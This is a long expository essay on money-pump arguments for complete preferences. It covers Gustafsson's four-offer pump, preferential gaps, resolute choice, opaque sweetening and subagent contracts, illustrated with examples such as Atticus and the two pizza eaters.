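At node 4, the orange lover still gains 50 cents from the swap but the apple lover objects, so there is a gap. At node 3, the agent therefore pays $9 for the orange to avoid paying $9.50. At node 2, it compares the apple minus $18.50 with the orange minus $9. The apple lover thinks the apple is worth $10 more, so it favours the apple by 50 cents, while the orange lover favours the orange. This is another gap, so the agent pays $18 at node 1. Four more offers at the start, priced the same way, would raise this to $36.

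If rationality requires precaution, this result means that gaps are even more dangerous than the one-dollar version suggests. But the agent is paying $18 to rule out an $18.50 payment that it would make only by choice. The more it pays for this protection, the harder it is to believe that rationality requires precaution.

### The other assumptions

The derivation of the precaution principle uses four of the argument's ten assumptions. These are the other six:

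| Assumption | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Principle of Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free |
| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | If your preferences would force you to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation |
| Possibility of the pump | A trader could make these four offers |
| Backward induction | You take your later choices into account, at least at nodes you can reach without being irrational |
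| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives souring on one side, it also survives some souring on the other |

The agent violates Unexploitability if it pays the dollar and precaution if it refuses. Gustafsson concludes that the preferences themselves are irrational, even for someone who never meets such a trader.

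The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that an agent may think it unlikely that anyone will try to exploit it in this way. Gustafsson replies that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on the situation you are in. This is a reasonable reply if the question is what rationality requires, but it gives us no reason to expect agents with gaps to lose much money, and he doesn't claim that they will.

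### Gaps that absorb sourings on one side only

The money pump works only if the agent has a preferential gap between the orange and the apple with two dollars less, and another between the apple and the orange with one dollar less. If either gap is missing, the agent keeps its money.

Suppose first that any souring of the orange makes the agent prefer the apple, so it prefers A to B−. It would then keep its apple at node 4, so it can safely go on from node 3. If it refuses the first two offers, it ends up with a free apple or a free orange, so it has no reason to pay for the apple. Suppose instead that any souring of the apple makes the agent prefer the orange, so it prefers B to both A− and A−−. It still takes the orange at node 3, but it prefers the orange to paying a dollar for the apple. So it refuses at nodes 1 and 2 and ends up with the orange, again without paying.

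A program that estimates each option separately always lacks at least one of these gaps, as we saw earlier, so this pump can't exploit it. To show that the program's preferences are irrational, Gustafsson has to assume that rationality requires symmetry. That assumption is plausible for apples and oranges, but less so for a program whose gaps come from measurement errors.

Some options may have no soured version. If someone has a gap between existing and never existing, it is hard to see how we could make never existing a dollar worse. Gustafsson excludes such cases by limiting the theory to outcomes that could result from a decision the agent might face.

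Calling the gaps "indifference" doesn't help the agent either. He describes someone who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and also between Austin and Boston minus a dollar, but prefers Boston to Boston minus a dollar. These preferences are complete but not transitive. He argues that a variation of the same pump would work on this person, because the indifference, like a gap, can persist when one option is made slightly worse.

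In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions of rationality under which the souring test and its variants reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the tests need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and suggest that such a problem arises only if the underlying relation is complete. Their result doesn't refute the pump, because it concerns what the tests show about a relation, not what a trader can do with a series of offers. But it does mean that we can't treat insensitivity to sourings as a fault in itself.

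### Resolute choice

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice and rejected Decision-Tree Separability, the assumption that only options still open matter. A resolute agent adopts a plan at the start and follows it, even at points where it would have chosen differently without the plan. Such an agent could plan to refuse all four offers.

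Gustafsson distinguishes six ways of being resolute and rejects each of them as an answer to money pumps:

| Approach | What the agent does after adopting a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | Follows it even if it prefers not to | It is irrational to choose against your overall preference |
| Revision | Changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it has to change its preferences to escape, the original ones were irrational |
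| Constraint | Becomes unable to deviate | Adopting a plan doesn't remove the ability to break it |
| Second-Order | Follows it out of a higher-level preference for steadfastness | That preference should already be part of its overall preferences |
| Fine-Grained | Treats keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | Having once made a plan is no reason to care about it |
| Conservative | Follows it unless it prefers not to | It wouldn't be irrational to deviate |

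Most of these objections matter more for agents with cyclic preferences. Such an agent can plan to keep A, but it prefers C when the trader offers it, so it has to override or change a preference to keep to its plan. An agent with gaps that plans to refuse all four offers never wants to deviate, because it prefers the result of the plan at nodes 1 and 2 and has a gap at nodes 3 and 4. The Conservative Approach is therefore enough to protect it.

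Gustafsson accepts that this approach would block his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that it does. At node 4, the agent must choose between A and B−. When it made its plan, it didn't prefer A to B−. Its only reason not to plan for B− was presumably that it could have had B instead, and B is no longer available. So it isn't irrational to take B− now. Taking B− would make its refusal of the orange at node 3 look foolish, but he holds that this doesn't affect what is rational at node 4.

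He seems right that deviating wouldn't be irrational, but the agent may only need to know that it won't deviate. Whether that knowledge is enough depends on how we treat an agent that can predict its own choices.

Some critics reject separability more directly. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. When the coin comes up heads, which means Abigail wins, the mother prefers to give Abigail the treat, apparently because of a toss that is already over. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Benjamin the treat after heads is a different outcome from giving it to him after tails. This is convincing about the mother, but it offers less help to someone who wants the past to matter in the pump, because an apple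 has the same taste and price whatever the agent turned down to get it.

Johanna Thoma raised a subtler problem in 2020. A money-pump argument uses the agent's preferences among the options still open to predict what it will do, but uses its preferences among the options open at the start to show that the result is bad. Thoma argues that neither standard can support both halves of the argument. Gustafsson replies that we can accept both, since they never conflict for someone who maximizes expected utility. If an agent's preferences force it to violate one of them, he says, the agent is irrational, which is what the argument was meant to show. This won't persuade someone who evaluates whole plans and accepts only the second standard. By that standard, the agent can refuse all four offers without making a mistake.

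The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability by appealing to updatelessness, the idea that an agent should choose for all the branches it might have ended up in, not only the one it is in. The post claims that success in some decision problems depends on this, but it doesn't work through an example. Here, an updateless agent could choose a complete plan before the first offer. It would then never choose the plan that leads to A−, because another plan leads to A.

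### An agent that knows how it will break a tie

Suppose the agent breaks every tie by choosing whichever option costs less money, and knows this. It is certain that it would keep its apple at node 4 rather than pay a dollar for the orange, and that it would refuse to pay $2 at node 2. So it knows that refusing the first offer will leave it with a free apple or a free orange. Yet the precaution principle requires it to pay the dollar.

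Gustafsson acknowledges that this seems puzzling. He answers that the derivation assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs, so its assumptions should be just as plausible when the agent is certain. He suspects that we are confusing the objection with a stronger claim, that an agent which is certain to follow its tie-breaking rule would be irrational to break it. That claim would block the derivation, but it contradicts separability.

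This answer is weaker than the rest of the argument. Future-Choice Independence rules out only the view that the rationality of a choice depends on what the agent will actually do. Gustafsson explicitly allows it to depend on what the agent *believes* it will do. So we can say that an agent with no idea how it will break the tie should take precautions, while an agent with good reason to be certain need not.

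An agent might be certain, on good evidence, that it will later choose Y, but then surprise itself by choosing X−. The first step of the derivation implies that this pair of choices is irrational. But the agent seems to have made a reasonable prediction that turned out to be wrong, and then a choice that separability permits. If so, the Irrationality of Single Sourings is false for agents with good reason to trust their later choices, and the precaution principle doesn't follow for them.

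A defender could answer that the agent controls its own choices, so it can't excuse them as if they were outside its control. But at node 1, the agent can only predict its choice at node 4, not make it. Backward induction lets the agent rely on such a prediction when it is based on a strict preference, so the defender would have to explain why the agent can't rely on an equally certain prediction based on a tie-breaking rule. One explanation is that rationality requires the agent to follow its preferences but not its tie-breaking rule. That difference is real, but it isn't obvious why it should matter to an agent that is certain what it will choose in both cases.

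### The history rule against the four offers

Suppose the agent knows it will follow the history rule. If it reaches node 4, it has already turned down B, so it must refuse B− and keep its apple. At node 3 it can therefore choose between a free orange and a free apple. At node 2 it has already turned down A−, so it can't accept A−−.

At node 1 the agent hasn't turned anything down yet, so the rule doesn't forbid it to pay the dollar. But the agent doesn't pay, because it foresees that refusing will leave it with A, which it prefers to A−, or with B, which is no worse than A−. The reasoning that led the cautious agent to pay now favours refusing, which can bring a gain but not a loss.

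| How the agent chooses | What it may end up with |
|---|---|
| Takes precautions against every choice that would be rational | A− |
| Stay-put rule | A |
| History rule, with foresight | A or B |
| Permissive rule, one swap at a time | A, B or B− |

The permissive agent may pay a dollar for the orange it could have had for free. But that isn't a sure loss by the usual standard, since the agent doesn't prefer its original apple to having the orange and one dollar less.

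Gustafsson's argument implies that an agent using the history rule is irrational to refuse the first offer, even though refusing saves its dollar. He could defend this by pointing out that the rule is optional. B− is a rational choice at node 4 for an agent with these preferences, and the agent's decision to rule it out doesn't change that. The disagreement is over whether an agent should guard against everything it could rationally do or only against what it might actually do. Only what the agent might actually do affects whether a trader can make money.

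*There are no coherence theorems* similarly separates the claim that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. It also describes one assumption crucial to money-pump arguments as likely false. An AI built to follow the history rule doesn't choose in the way separability permits, so this pump gives no reason to expect the AI to lose money or complete its preferences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proves more general results about a related rule.

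### The axioms that depend on completeness

Gustafsson's case for the other three axioms of expected utility theory also depends on these four offers. Each axiom can fail in several ways, and he has no separate pump for the cases that involve a gap:

| Requirement | Does his argument need completeness? | Violation that he leaves to completeness |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles of strict preference | No | None |
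| Bradley's stronger no-cycle condition | No | None |
| Mixing in a third option never reverses a preference | No | None |
| Transitivity | Yes | Preferring X to Y and Y to Z, with a gap between X and Z |
| Independence | Yes | Preferring X to Y, with a gap once a third option is mixed into both |
| Continuity | Yes | Preferring X to Y and Y to Z, with a gap between Y and mixtures of X and Z |

The laptop program that runs out of time violates transitivity in the way the table describes. It has no cycle to exploit, so Gustafsson's case against it depends on the argument for completeness.

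His money pump for independence shows where the argument uses completeness. Suppose you prefer A to B, but prefer a lottery between B and C to the same lottery with A in place of B. You start with the lottery you prefer, and the trader offers to let you keep it for a small fee. If you refuse and the lottery gives you B, the trader will offer to swap it for A. You know you would accept, so refusing effectively gives you the lottery you like less. You therefore pay the fee, although you could have kept your lottery for free by refusing both offers.

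This works because your preference reverses once C is mixed in. If you had a gap between the two lotteries instead, you wouldn't need to pay to avoid either one. One version of Mira, the owner of the marbles and matchsticks, has such a gap between the Hard Game and what she already has. Gustafsson relies on completeness to rule out cases like hers. He also needs transitivity to extend the argument to someone who is indifferent between the two lotteries, and his argument for transitivity uses completeness too.

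Gustafsson's argument for continuity assumes completeness, transitivity and independence, and even with these assumptions he claims only that it gives almost a money pump. In his example, a person prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any risk of sudden death to get the second. If she has two candy bars and a tiny risk of death, she will pay a fixed amount to remove the risk, however small it is. The trader almost certainly gives up nothing, but he takes on a tiny chance of having to deliver something valuable. Gustafsson concedes that the principle against making such a payment may be less plausible than the one against paying for something you could have kept for free. *On Money-Pump Arguments* attributes the "almost" to his argument for completeness, but he applies it only to continuity.

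If the four-offer pump fails, Gustafsson's book still gives arguments against cycles and against preferences that reverse when a third option is mixed in. Walter Bossert, Yves Sprumont and Kotaro Suzumura claimed in 2005 that the stronger no-cycle condition, which Bradley defends, is exactly what an agent needs to avoid money pumps. Gustafsson disagrees, citing his pumps against agents that meet this condition but violate completeness or independence. If an agent's preferences form a preorder and never reverse when a third option is mixed in, the four-offer pump is the only forcing pump in his book that could make it lose money because its preferences are incomplete.

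## Two one-dollar gains refused: the example of Atticus

An agent that refuses every swap across a gap is safe from the money pumps above, but it may also refuse trades that would make it richer. Suppose an agent called Atticus consists of two subagents, each with a veto. One values an apple at $10 more than an orange, and the other values an orange at $10 more than an apple. Atticus has an apple. A trader offers him an orange and a dollar for it, and announces that he will then offer an apple and another dollar for the orange. If Atticus accepted both offers, he would have an apple and two dollars. But the subagent that prefers apples sees the first swap as a $9 loss and vetoes it, so Atticus keeps his apple and gains neither dollar.

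There is no limit to how much he can miss out on this way. If the trader were willing to repeat the pair of offers 50 times, Atticus could finish with an apple and $100. But each swap adds only a dollar, which isn't enough to make him prefer it, so he refuses the first one.

Some writers conclude that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses but will generally miss sure gains. Critics reply that this follows only if we model Atticus as a committee of subagents with vetoes, and that an agent with the same preferences but no subagents could consistently accept both offers.

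The critics are right that Atticus's preferences allow him to make both swaps. He has a gap between the apple and the orange plus a dollar, and another between the orange plus a dollar and the apple plus two dollars, so neither swap gives him something he likes less. But he could make both swaps without getting rid of the subagents. Both subagents prefer an apple plus two dollars to an apple, so they would accept unanimously if they voted on the two swaps as a package. Getting rid of the subagents also wouldn't guarantee that he makes the swaps, because a single evaluator who follows the stay-put rule refuses the first one, as the committee does.

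### The same preferences under three rules

We can see how much depends on the rule by comparing this deal with one in which the trader charges Atticus a dollar for each swap instead of paying him one. Suppose Atticus could also be a planner, who knows all the offers in advance. He picks a final outcome to which he prefers no other available outcome, then makes the swaps that lead to it.

| Rule | Possible results when each swap pays $1 | Possible results when each swap costs $1 |
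|---|---|---|
| Stay-put rule | Apple | Apple |
| Permissive rule, one swap at a time | Apple; orange + $1; apple + $2 | Apple; orange − $1; apple − $2 |
| Planner | Orange + $1; apple + $2 | Apple; orange − $1 |

Under the stay-put rule, Atticus avoids the fees but misses the bonuses. Under the permissive rule, he might get both bonuses or pay both fees. If he tosses a fair coin at each gap, on average he gains 75 cents from the bonuses and loses 75 cents to the fees. The planner always gains at least a dollar from the bonuses. He never pays more than one fee, and if he pays it, he ends up with an orange. His outcome is never strictly worse than another he could have had.

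Atticus has the same preferences in every row, so he misses the gain because of the rule for gaps. The history rule wouldn't be enough to prevent this. It stops him from paying two dollars to get his apple back, but it still lets him refuse the first bonus, since his apple isn't worse than the orange and dollar he turned down.

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe a permissive agent that loses money in a similar loop. It swaps A for B, pays ten cents to upgrade B to B+, and then swaps B+ for A. Its preferences require only the upgrade. The other two swaps are between options separated by a preferential gap, so it can refuse them, and a planner who started with A would never complete the loop.

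Looking ahead doesn't help Atticus if he applies the stay-put rule to each swap. He knows that if he accepted the first offer, he would then refuse to trade the orange and a dollar for the apple and two dollars. He would be left with the orange and a dollar, which he doesn't prefer to his apple, so he refuses the first offer.

Complete preferences don't guarantee the gain either. An apple lover on its own would also refuse if it looked only at the current swap. *Why Not Subagents?* calls this myopic trading. If the apple lover looked ahead, it would foresee trading the orange back, so it would accept both offers. A strict preference helps here because it makes the later choice predictable.

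An agent can also miss a gain when it has no current option to keep. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Brian Hedden about two boxes, one with tickets for a safari and the other with tickets for a scuba-diving holiday. On Monday you put $50 in one of them, and on Tuesday you take one box. You don't prefer either holiday to the other, even when $50 is added to one of them. Under the permissive rule, you may put the money in the safari box and then take the scuba box, although you could have had the scuba holiday and the $50. The stay-put rule doesn't apply, because you don't have either holiday yet.

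A planner would take whichever box has the money in it. Adam Elga objects to requiring this because someone who came across the same two boxes on Tuesday, without having put the money in, could take either. Gustafsson objects to the history rule on the same grounds. Hedden himself seems to accept that taking the box without the money can be rational. Bradley finds that choice intuitively irrational, and so denies that you may always choose an option when you prefer nothing else to it.

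### A coin decides what Atticus starts with

In another version of the example, Atticus has to choose a policy before he knows which fruit he will have. A fair coin decides, and the trader then offers him the other fruit plus a dollar:

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Apple | Orange |
| Swap | Orange + $1 | Apple + $1 |

When Atticus could make both swaps in turn, both members gained from the whole deal. Here, the swap disappoints one of them however the coin lands. For example, if it lands heads, the apple lover would rather have kept the apple. But swapping gives Atticus the same even chance of either fruit as refusing does, plus a dollar.

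*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) poses a problem with the same structure. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets A and which gets B, and you see that the right-hand box also has a dollar in it. You have no preference between A and B, and adding a dollar to either doesn't create one. Must you take the right-hand box? Taking it corresponds to swapping, and taking the left-hand box corresponds to refusing. The only difference is that Atticus will know which fruit he has when the time comes to swap. He will then have no preference for swapping, so he needs to stick to his policy.

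Philosophers disagree because two plausible principles conflict:

- Stochastic Dominance: prefer a gamble if, for every possible outcome, it gives you at least as good a chance of something at least as preferred, and for some outcome it gives you a better chance.
- Statewise Maximality: you may lack a preference for a gamble if you know that, whatever happens, you won't prefer its outcome to the outcome of the alternative.

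Stochastic Dominance requires Atticus to prefer swapping. Both policies give him a 50% chance of something at least as good as an apple, but only swapping gives him any chance of something at least as good as an apple and a dollar. The same is true of the orange. Statewise Maximality lets him refuse, because he has a gap between the two outcomes whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism, which allows an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one way of completing your preferences. If the committee's apple lover values an apple at 10, an orange at 0 and a dollar at 1, refusing has an expected value of 5 and swapping has an expected value of 6. The expected values are the same for the orange lover, so both members vote to swap if they vote before the coin lands.

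This result depends on the coin being nearly fair. If the chance of heads is h, the apple lover values refusing at 10h and swapping at 10(1 − h) + 1, so it votes to swap only if h is at most 55%. The orange lover votes to swap only if h is at least 45%. This range narrows as the members care more about their favourite fruits. If there is no limit to how much they might care, the coin must be exactly fair.

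Bales and colleagues count this sensitivity to the odds against prospectism. Hare supports prospectism by comparing the two boxes with a single box that contains A or B, which you can take with or without a dollar. You should clearly take the dollar with the single box, and your chances of each prize are the same in both cases. But with one box you should take the dollar whatever the odds of A and B, because you will be better off with it whichever prize is inside. So the one-box case, they argue, doesn't straightforwardly support a theory on which the right choice with two boxes depends on the odds. This weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that refusing is permissible in the disputed case, where the coin is fair.

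### The argument for swapping

One reason to let Atticus refuse is that he knows he won't prefer the swap once he sees how the coin landed, so it seems he may adopt that attitude now. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that we can't always adopt an attitude just because we know we will have it later. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays a dollar if a fair coin lands heads and one that pays a dollar if it lands tails. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you know you won't be once the coin lands.

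They also argue from the considerations that make the outcomes hard to compare. Suppose someone has a gap between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. A coin toss determines which career she gets, and she can switch to the other career with a dollar added to the salary. Switching doesn't change her overall prospects of fulfilment, because she would lose as much if the coin landed one way as she would gain if it landed the other. The salary difference cancels out in the same way, so the only net change is the extra dollar.

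Bales and colleagues show that it can be a mistake to count considerations separately. In their example, a fire has destroyed your clothes, and a charity offers you one of two boxes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | Suit-shop voucher, suit and $1 | Casual-clothes voucher and $1 |
| Left-hand box | Casual-clothes voucher and suit | Suit-shop voucher |

Both boxes give you an even chance of each voucher and of a suit, so if we count these separately, the dollar makes the right-hand box better. But you most want a suit together with casual clothes, and only the left-hand box offers that combination. This is a good objection to counting items separately when some are worth more together. It doesn't refute Stochastic Dominance, which never requires you to take the right-hand box, because only the left-hand box gives you a chance of the best outcome.

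Francis and Gustafsson also have a direct proof that avoids listing considerations. It adds an outcome that is worse than both fruits in every way, such as eating poison. Suppose three states are equally likely:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

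Each gamble is the one above it with a fruit and the poison swapped. Apples and poison are easy to compare, so you shouldn't care which of two equally likely states has the apple and which has the poison. The same is true of oranges and poison. So you should be indifferent between each gamble and the next and, by transitivity, between gambles 1 and 4.

These two gambles both give you poison in state 3. The Sure-Thing Principle tells you to ignore states where two gambles have the same outcome, so you should also be indifferent between "apple in state 1, orange in state 2" and "orange in state 1, apple in state 2". Atticus should therefore be indifferent between refusing and having the fruits the other way round. Swapping gives him the fruits the other way round plus a dollar in each state, so he should prefer to swap.

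The argument is strong because anyone who rejects its conclusion has to give up transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle, or the idea that it doesn't matter which of two equally likely states has the apple and which has the poison. Ralf Bader had earlier defended the same conclusion in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017).

Swapping is also compatible with Negative Dominance, the principle that Lederman used against the coin flip between Mira's two unwanted trades. The principle requires only that Atticus prefer some outcome of swapping to some outcome of refusing, and he prefers an apple and a dollar to an apple. Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance, but someone who disagrees with them about Mira can still think that Atticus should swap.

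### What it costs to refuse

In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) argues that letting Atticus refuse leads to intransitive preferences. Doody's target is the Never Worse Principle, which says you don't have to prefer one option to another if the other never does worse. This principle is nearly the same as Statewise Maximality.

Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, explains the argument with two buttons. Suppose you will get an orange if a fair coin lands heads and an apple if it lands tails. One button moves the apple from tails to heads, and the other moves the orange from heads to tails. Neither button changes your chance of getting the fruit it moves, so you should be indifferent to pressing either one, assuming that having one fruit doesn't change the value of the other. By transitivity, you should also be indifferent between pressing both and pressing neither. If pressing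 both also earns you $20, you should then prefer to press both. But under the Never Worse Principle you needn't, because you have a gap between the two results however the coin lands. If you accept the earlier steps but don't prefer to press both, your preferences are intransitive.

Doody concludes that a trader could money-pump you, and considers this more serious than the money pump against gaps. How serious it is depends on what your preferences are like. If you merely lack a preference for pressing both buttons, the trader has to get you to make a swap across a gap, which you may refuse, as in the two-offer pump. The problem is worse if you adopt a stronger principle, on which you must prefer a gamble that is sometimes better and never worse. Francis and Gustafsson show that this produces a cycle:

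| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple + $1 | Orange | Apple |
| 2 | Apple | Apple + $1 | Orange |
| 3 | Orange | Apple | Apple + $1 |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in state 1, and there is a gap between them in the other two states, so the stronger principle requires preferring gamble 1. For the same reason, it requires preferring gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1, which completes a cycle. Yet all three gambles give the same chances of the same prizes. A trader can use a forcing pump on someone with these preferences. Francis and Gustafsson point out that the best pumps against cycles need fewer assumptions than the pumps against gaps.

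Those who think Atticus must swap also face a difficulty. In another of Doody's examples, there are two boxes, a large one containing $20 and a regular one without it. Each also contains one of two holidays, assigned by a coin toss, and you have a preferential gap between the holidays. You can pay $2.50 for the large box or roll a die. If you roll a 1, you get the regular box. Otherwise, you get the large box free.

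Whether you pay or roll, you have an even chance of each holiday. Paying also leaves you with $17.50, while rolling leaves you with $16.67 on average. So if only your chances matter and you value every dollar equally, you must pay. But rolling never gives you something worse than paying would have, and five times out of six it saves you $2.50. Doody thinks anyone who says you must pay has to explain why rolling seems permissible. A defender can answer that the risk of losing the whole bonus costs more on average than the fee. That is correct, but the answer assumes that differences in value when the coin lands heads can cancel out differences when it lands tails, and anyone who thinks Atticus may refuse denies this.

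### When the options are children

Atticus would get back an apple as good as the one he gave up, but critics object that many human attachments don't work like this. They imagine a man who is going to have a child and has no preference between the children he might have. If a powerful being offered him a reward after the birth to rewind history so that he had a different child, he would refuse. Before the birth, the being points out that he will pass up free money, and offers him a pill that would make him permanently indifferent between all his possible children. If he took it, he would later agree to wipe out his own child, and everyone else in that history, for half a cent.

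The reply is that Atticus's attachment depends on who already exists, because ending the life of someone who exists is much worse than never having created them. So he has no preference between the children before either exists, but a very strong one afterwards. The committee with vetoes doesn't describe him well, and its defenders accept that it doesn't fit every human value.

This reply also explains why his refusal isn't a missed gain. If the being rewound history twice and gave him back a child just like his first, he would have some extra money, but he would also have agreed twice to erase people, so he would not be back where he started. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* makes a similar point that money pumps depend on the assumption that we can speak of trading an outcome without including its whole history. That assumption is reasonable for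 apples, less so for homes and friendships, and not at all for children.

### Reasons to form preferences, and reasons not to

Some of those who use the Atticus example think that missed gains put pressure on agents to fill the gaps in their preferences. But they also see pressure against filling them, because each new preference might complete a cycle and expose the agent to the classic money pump that Gustafsson describes. On this view, an agent without enough time or computing power to check its preferences for cycles may do better to leave some gaps.

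If an agent fills its gaps carelessly, the risk of a cycle grows quickly with the number of options. Suppose it has gaps between all its options and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which one to prefer. With three options, two of the eight possible results are cycles, so the risk is 25%. The risk is about 63% with four options and 88% with five. An agent that ranks all its options in a single list avoids cycles, but it has to find a place for every option, including those it doesn't know how to compare.

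The pressure to form preferences is weaker than the example of Atticus suggests, because a planner who knows what the trader will offer can avoid missing gains and still keep the gaps in his preferences. If offers arrive without warning, Atticus could follow a policy of swapping across a gap whenever someone pays him to and refusing whenever swapping costs him money. With this policy, he gets both bonuses in the original deal, avoids both fees in its mirror image, and swaps when a coin decides which fruit he has.

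With this policy, however, Atticus trades apples and oranges as if he were indifferent between them, so his behaviour no longer shows a gap. The policy can also leave one of his subagents worse off. If the trader only offers oranges for apples, Atticus ends up with an orange and a dollar, which the apple lover counts as a loss of $9. The apple lover therefore has a reason to give up its veto only if it expects enough offers of apples for oranges.

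## A contract between two pizza eaters: do incomplete preferences complete themselves?

If the apple lover gives up its veto in return for enough good trades, it strikes a bargain with the orange lover. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that subagents generally have an incentive to strike such bargains, and that the bargains complete the preferences of the agent the subagents form. The essay retracts Wentworth's 2019 claim that an agent with incomplete preferences isn't necessarily following a dominated strategy. He now thinks it is, because it could bind itself to more complete preferences and do better even by its original ones.

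Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, changed his mind with an argument about two traders. Alice and Bob form a market in which both must approve any deal an outsider offers. One deal takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so they miss a net gain of two peppers, much as Atticus missed his two dollars. Soares argued that people who want peppers would accept both deals, and Alice would give Bob one of her two extra peppers.

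Wentworth objected that this requires a side payment. Soares then ruled out side payments and supposed that the outsider will make one of two offers, with equal probability. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. Whoever stands to lose will veto the offer if they wait to see it, but if they agree beforehand to accept either one, each expects to gain almost $500,000.

### The contract

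Wentworth and Lorell use themselves as the two subagents in *Why Not Subagents?*. They have to share a pizza, and their utilities are:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David ranks anchovy above both and John ranks it below both, so the pair has a gap between anchovy and each of the others. From time to time someone offers to swap their pizza for another, chosen at random, and they accept only if both men prefer the new one. John therefore vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

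The contract removes both vetoes. John lets the pair trade mushroom for anchovy, and in return David lets them trade anchovy for pepperoni. The pair now ranks all five pizzas, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Adding the two men's utilities gives the same ranking.

To see what they gain, suppose they will get just one offer, equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. They sign before they know which pizza they will start with, and think it equally likely to be mushroom or anchovy. With the vetoes in place, they swap only if they have mushroom and someone offers pepperoni. With the contract, they also swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni. Each of these extra swaps has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6:

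| Final pizza | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Pepperoni | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Anchovy | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Anchovy gains 1/6 from mushroom and loses 1/6 to pepperoni, so its probability stays the same. Overall, the contract moves a probability of 1/6 from mushroom to pepperoni. Each man values pepperoni at one more than mushroom, so each gains 1/6 in expected utility.

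The contract is less attractive to David if they will probably start with anchovy. Suppose the chances are 1/4 for mushroom and 3/4 for anchovy. Mushroom then becomes anchovy with probability 1/12, but anchovy becomes pepperoni with probability 1/4. David would lose 1/12 in expected utility and John would gain 5/12, so David would refuse to sign.

Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize the contract. When the two men sign it, David gives up his veto with a probability of only 1/3. Anchovy then turns into pepperoni with probability 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, which exactly offsets the probability that anchovy gains from mushroom. The net effect is again only to move probability from mushroom to pepperoni, this time 1/12, and each man gains 1/12.

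David's probability of giving way doesn't have to be exactly 1/3. If John always gives way, David gains as long as his own probability is below 2/3, and John gains as long as David's is above 1/6. But we can tell that 1/3 benefits both men just from knowing that they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, without knowing how strongly they feel about anchovy.

In this set-up, both men also have a reason to sign only if they don't yet know which pizza they have. If they know they have mushroom, John has no reason to sign. They would swap mushroom for pepperoni anyway if someone offered it, so giving way could only get him anchovy. If they know they have anchovy, David has no reason to sign.

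### When a contract can help

The general argument in *Why Not Subagents?* applies to agents with strongly incomplete preferences, meaning that for some options A, B and C, the agent prefers B to A but has a gap between C and each of them. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. Another example is an apple, the same apple plus a dollar, and an orange. So an agent's preferences are strongly incomplete if a gap remains after one option is sweetened and the sweetened version is also among the available options.

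Suppose the agent adds a preference for C over A with probability p, and a preference for B over C with probability q. The first change makes C a more likely final outcome and the second makes it less likely, both continuously. We want to find values of p and q that leave the probability of C where it was:

1. Set both p and q to 1, and check whether C has become more or less likely than it was originally.
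2. If C has become less likely, keep p at 1 and lower q. At q = 0, C would be more likely than it was originally. Since its probability changes continuously, some value of q in between leaves it unchanged. (In the second pizza example, this value was 1/3.)
3. If C has become more likely, keep q at 1 and lower p in the same way.

With these values of p and q, C's probability stays the same while some of A's probability shifts to B. This is an improvement under the agent's original preferences.

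The third step assumes that C had some probability initially. Otherwise C can't become less likely, so nothing offsets the increase. That is the formal reason there is no deal when the men know they have mushroom. The proof also fails if one of the swaps can never happen. Lorell acknowledges this second problem, which is common because many changes are irreversible. If C is a state in which somebody has died, no later trade leads from C to B.

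Jesse Richardson asks what happens if the only offers are to swap mushroom for anchovy and to swap anchovy for pepperoni, and the second kind comes three times as often. As he understands the contract, John would always give way and David would do so with probability 1/3. Suppose the men have mushroom and get one offer of each kind, in that order. They end up with pepperoni with probability 1/3 and with anchovy otherwise. John's expected utility is then 5/3, less than the 2 he gets from mushroom.

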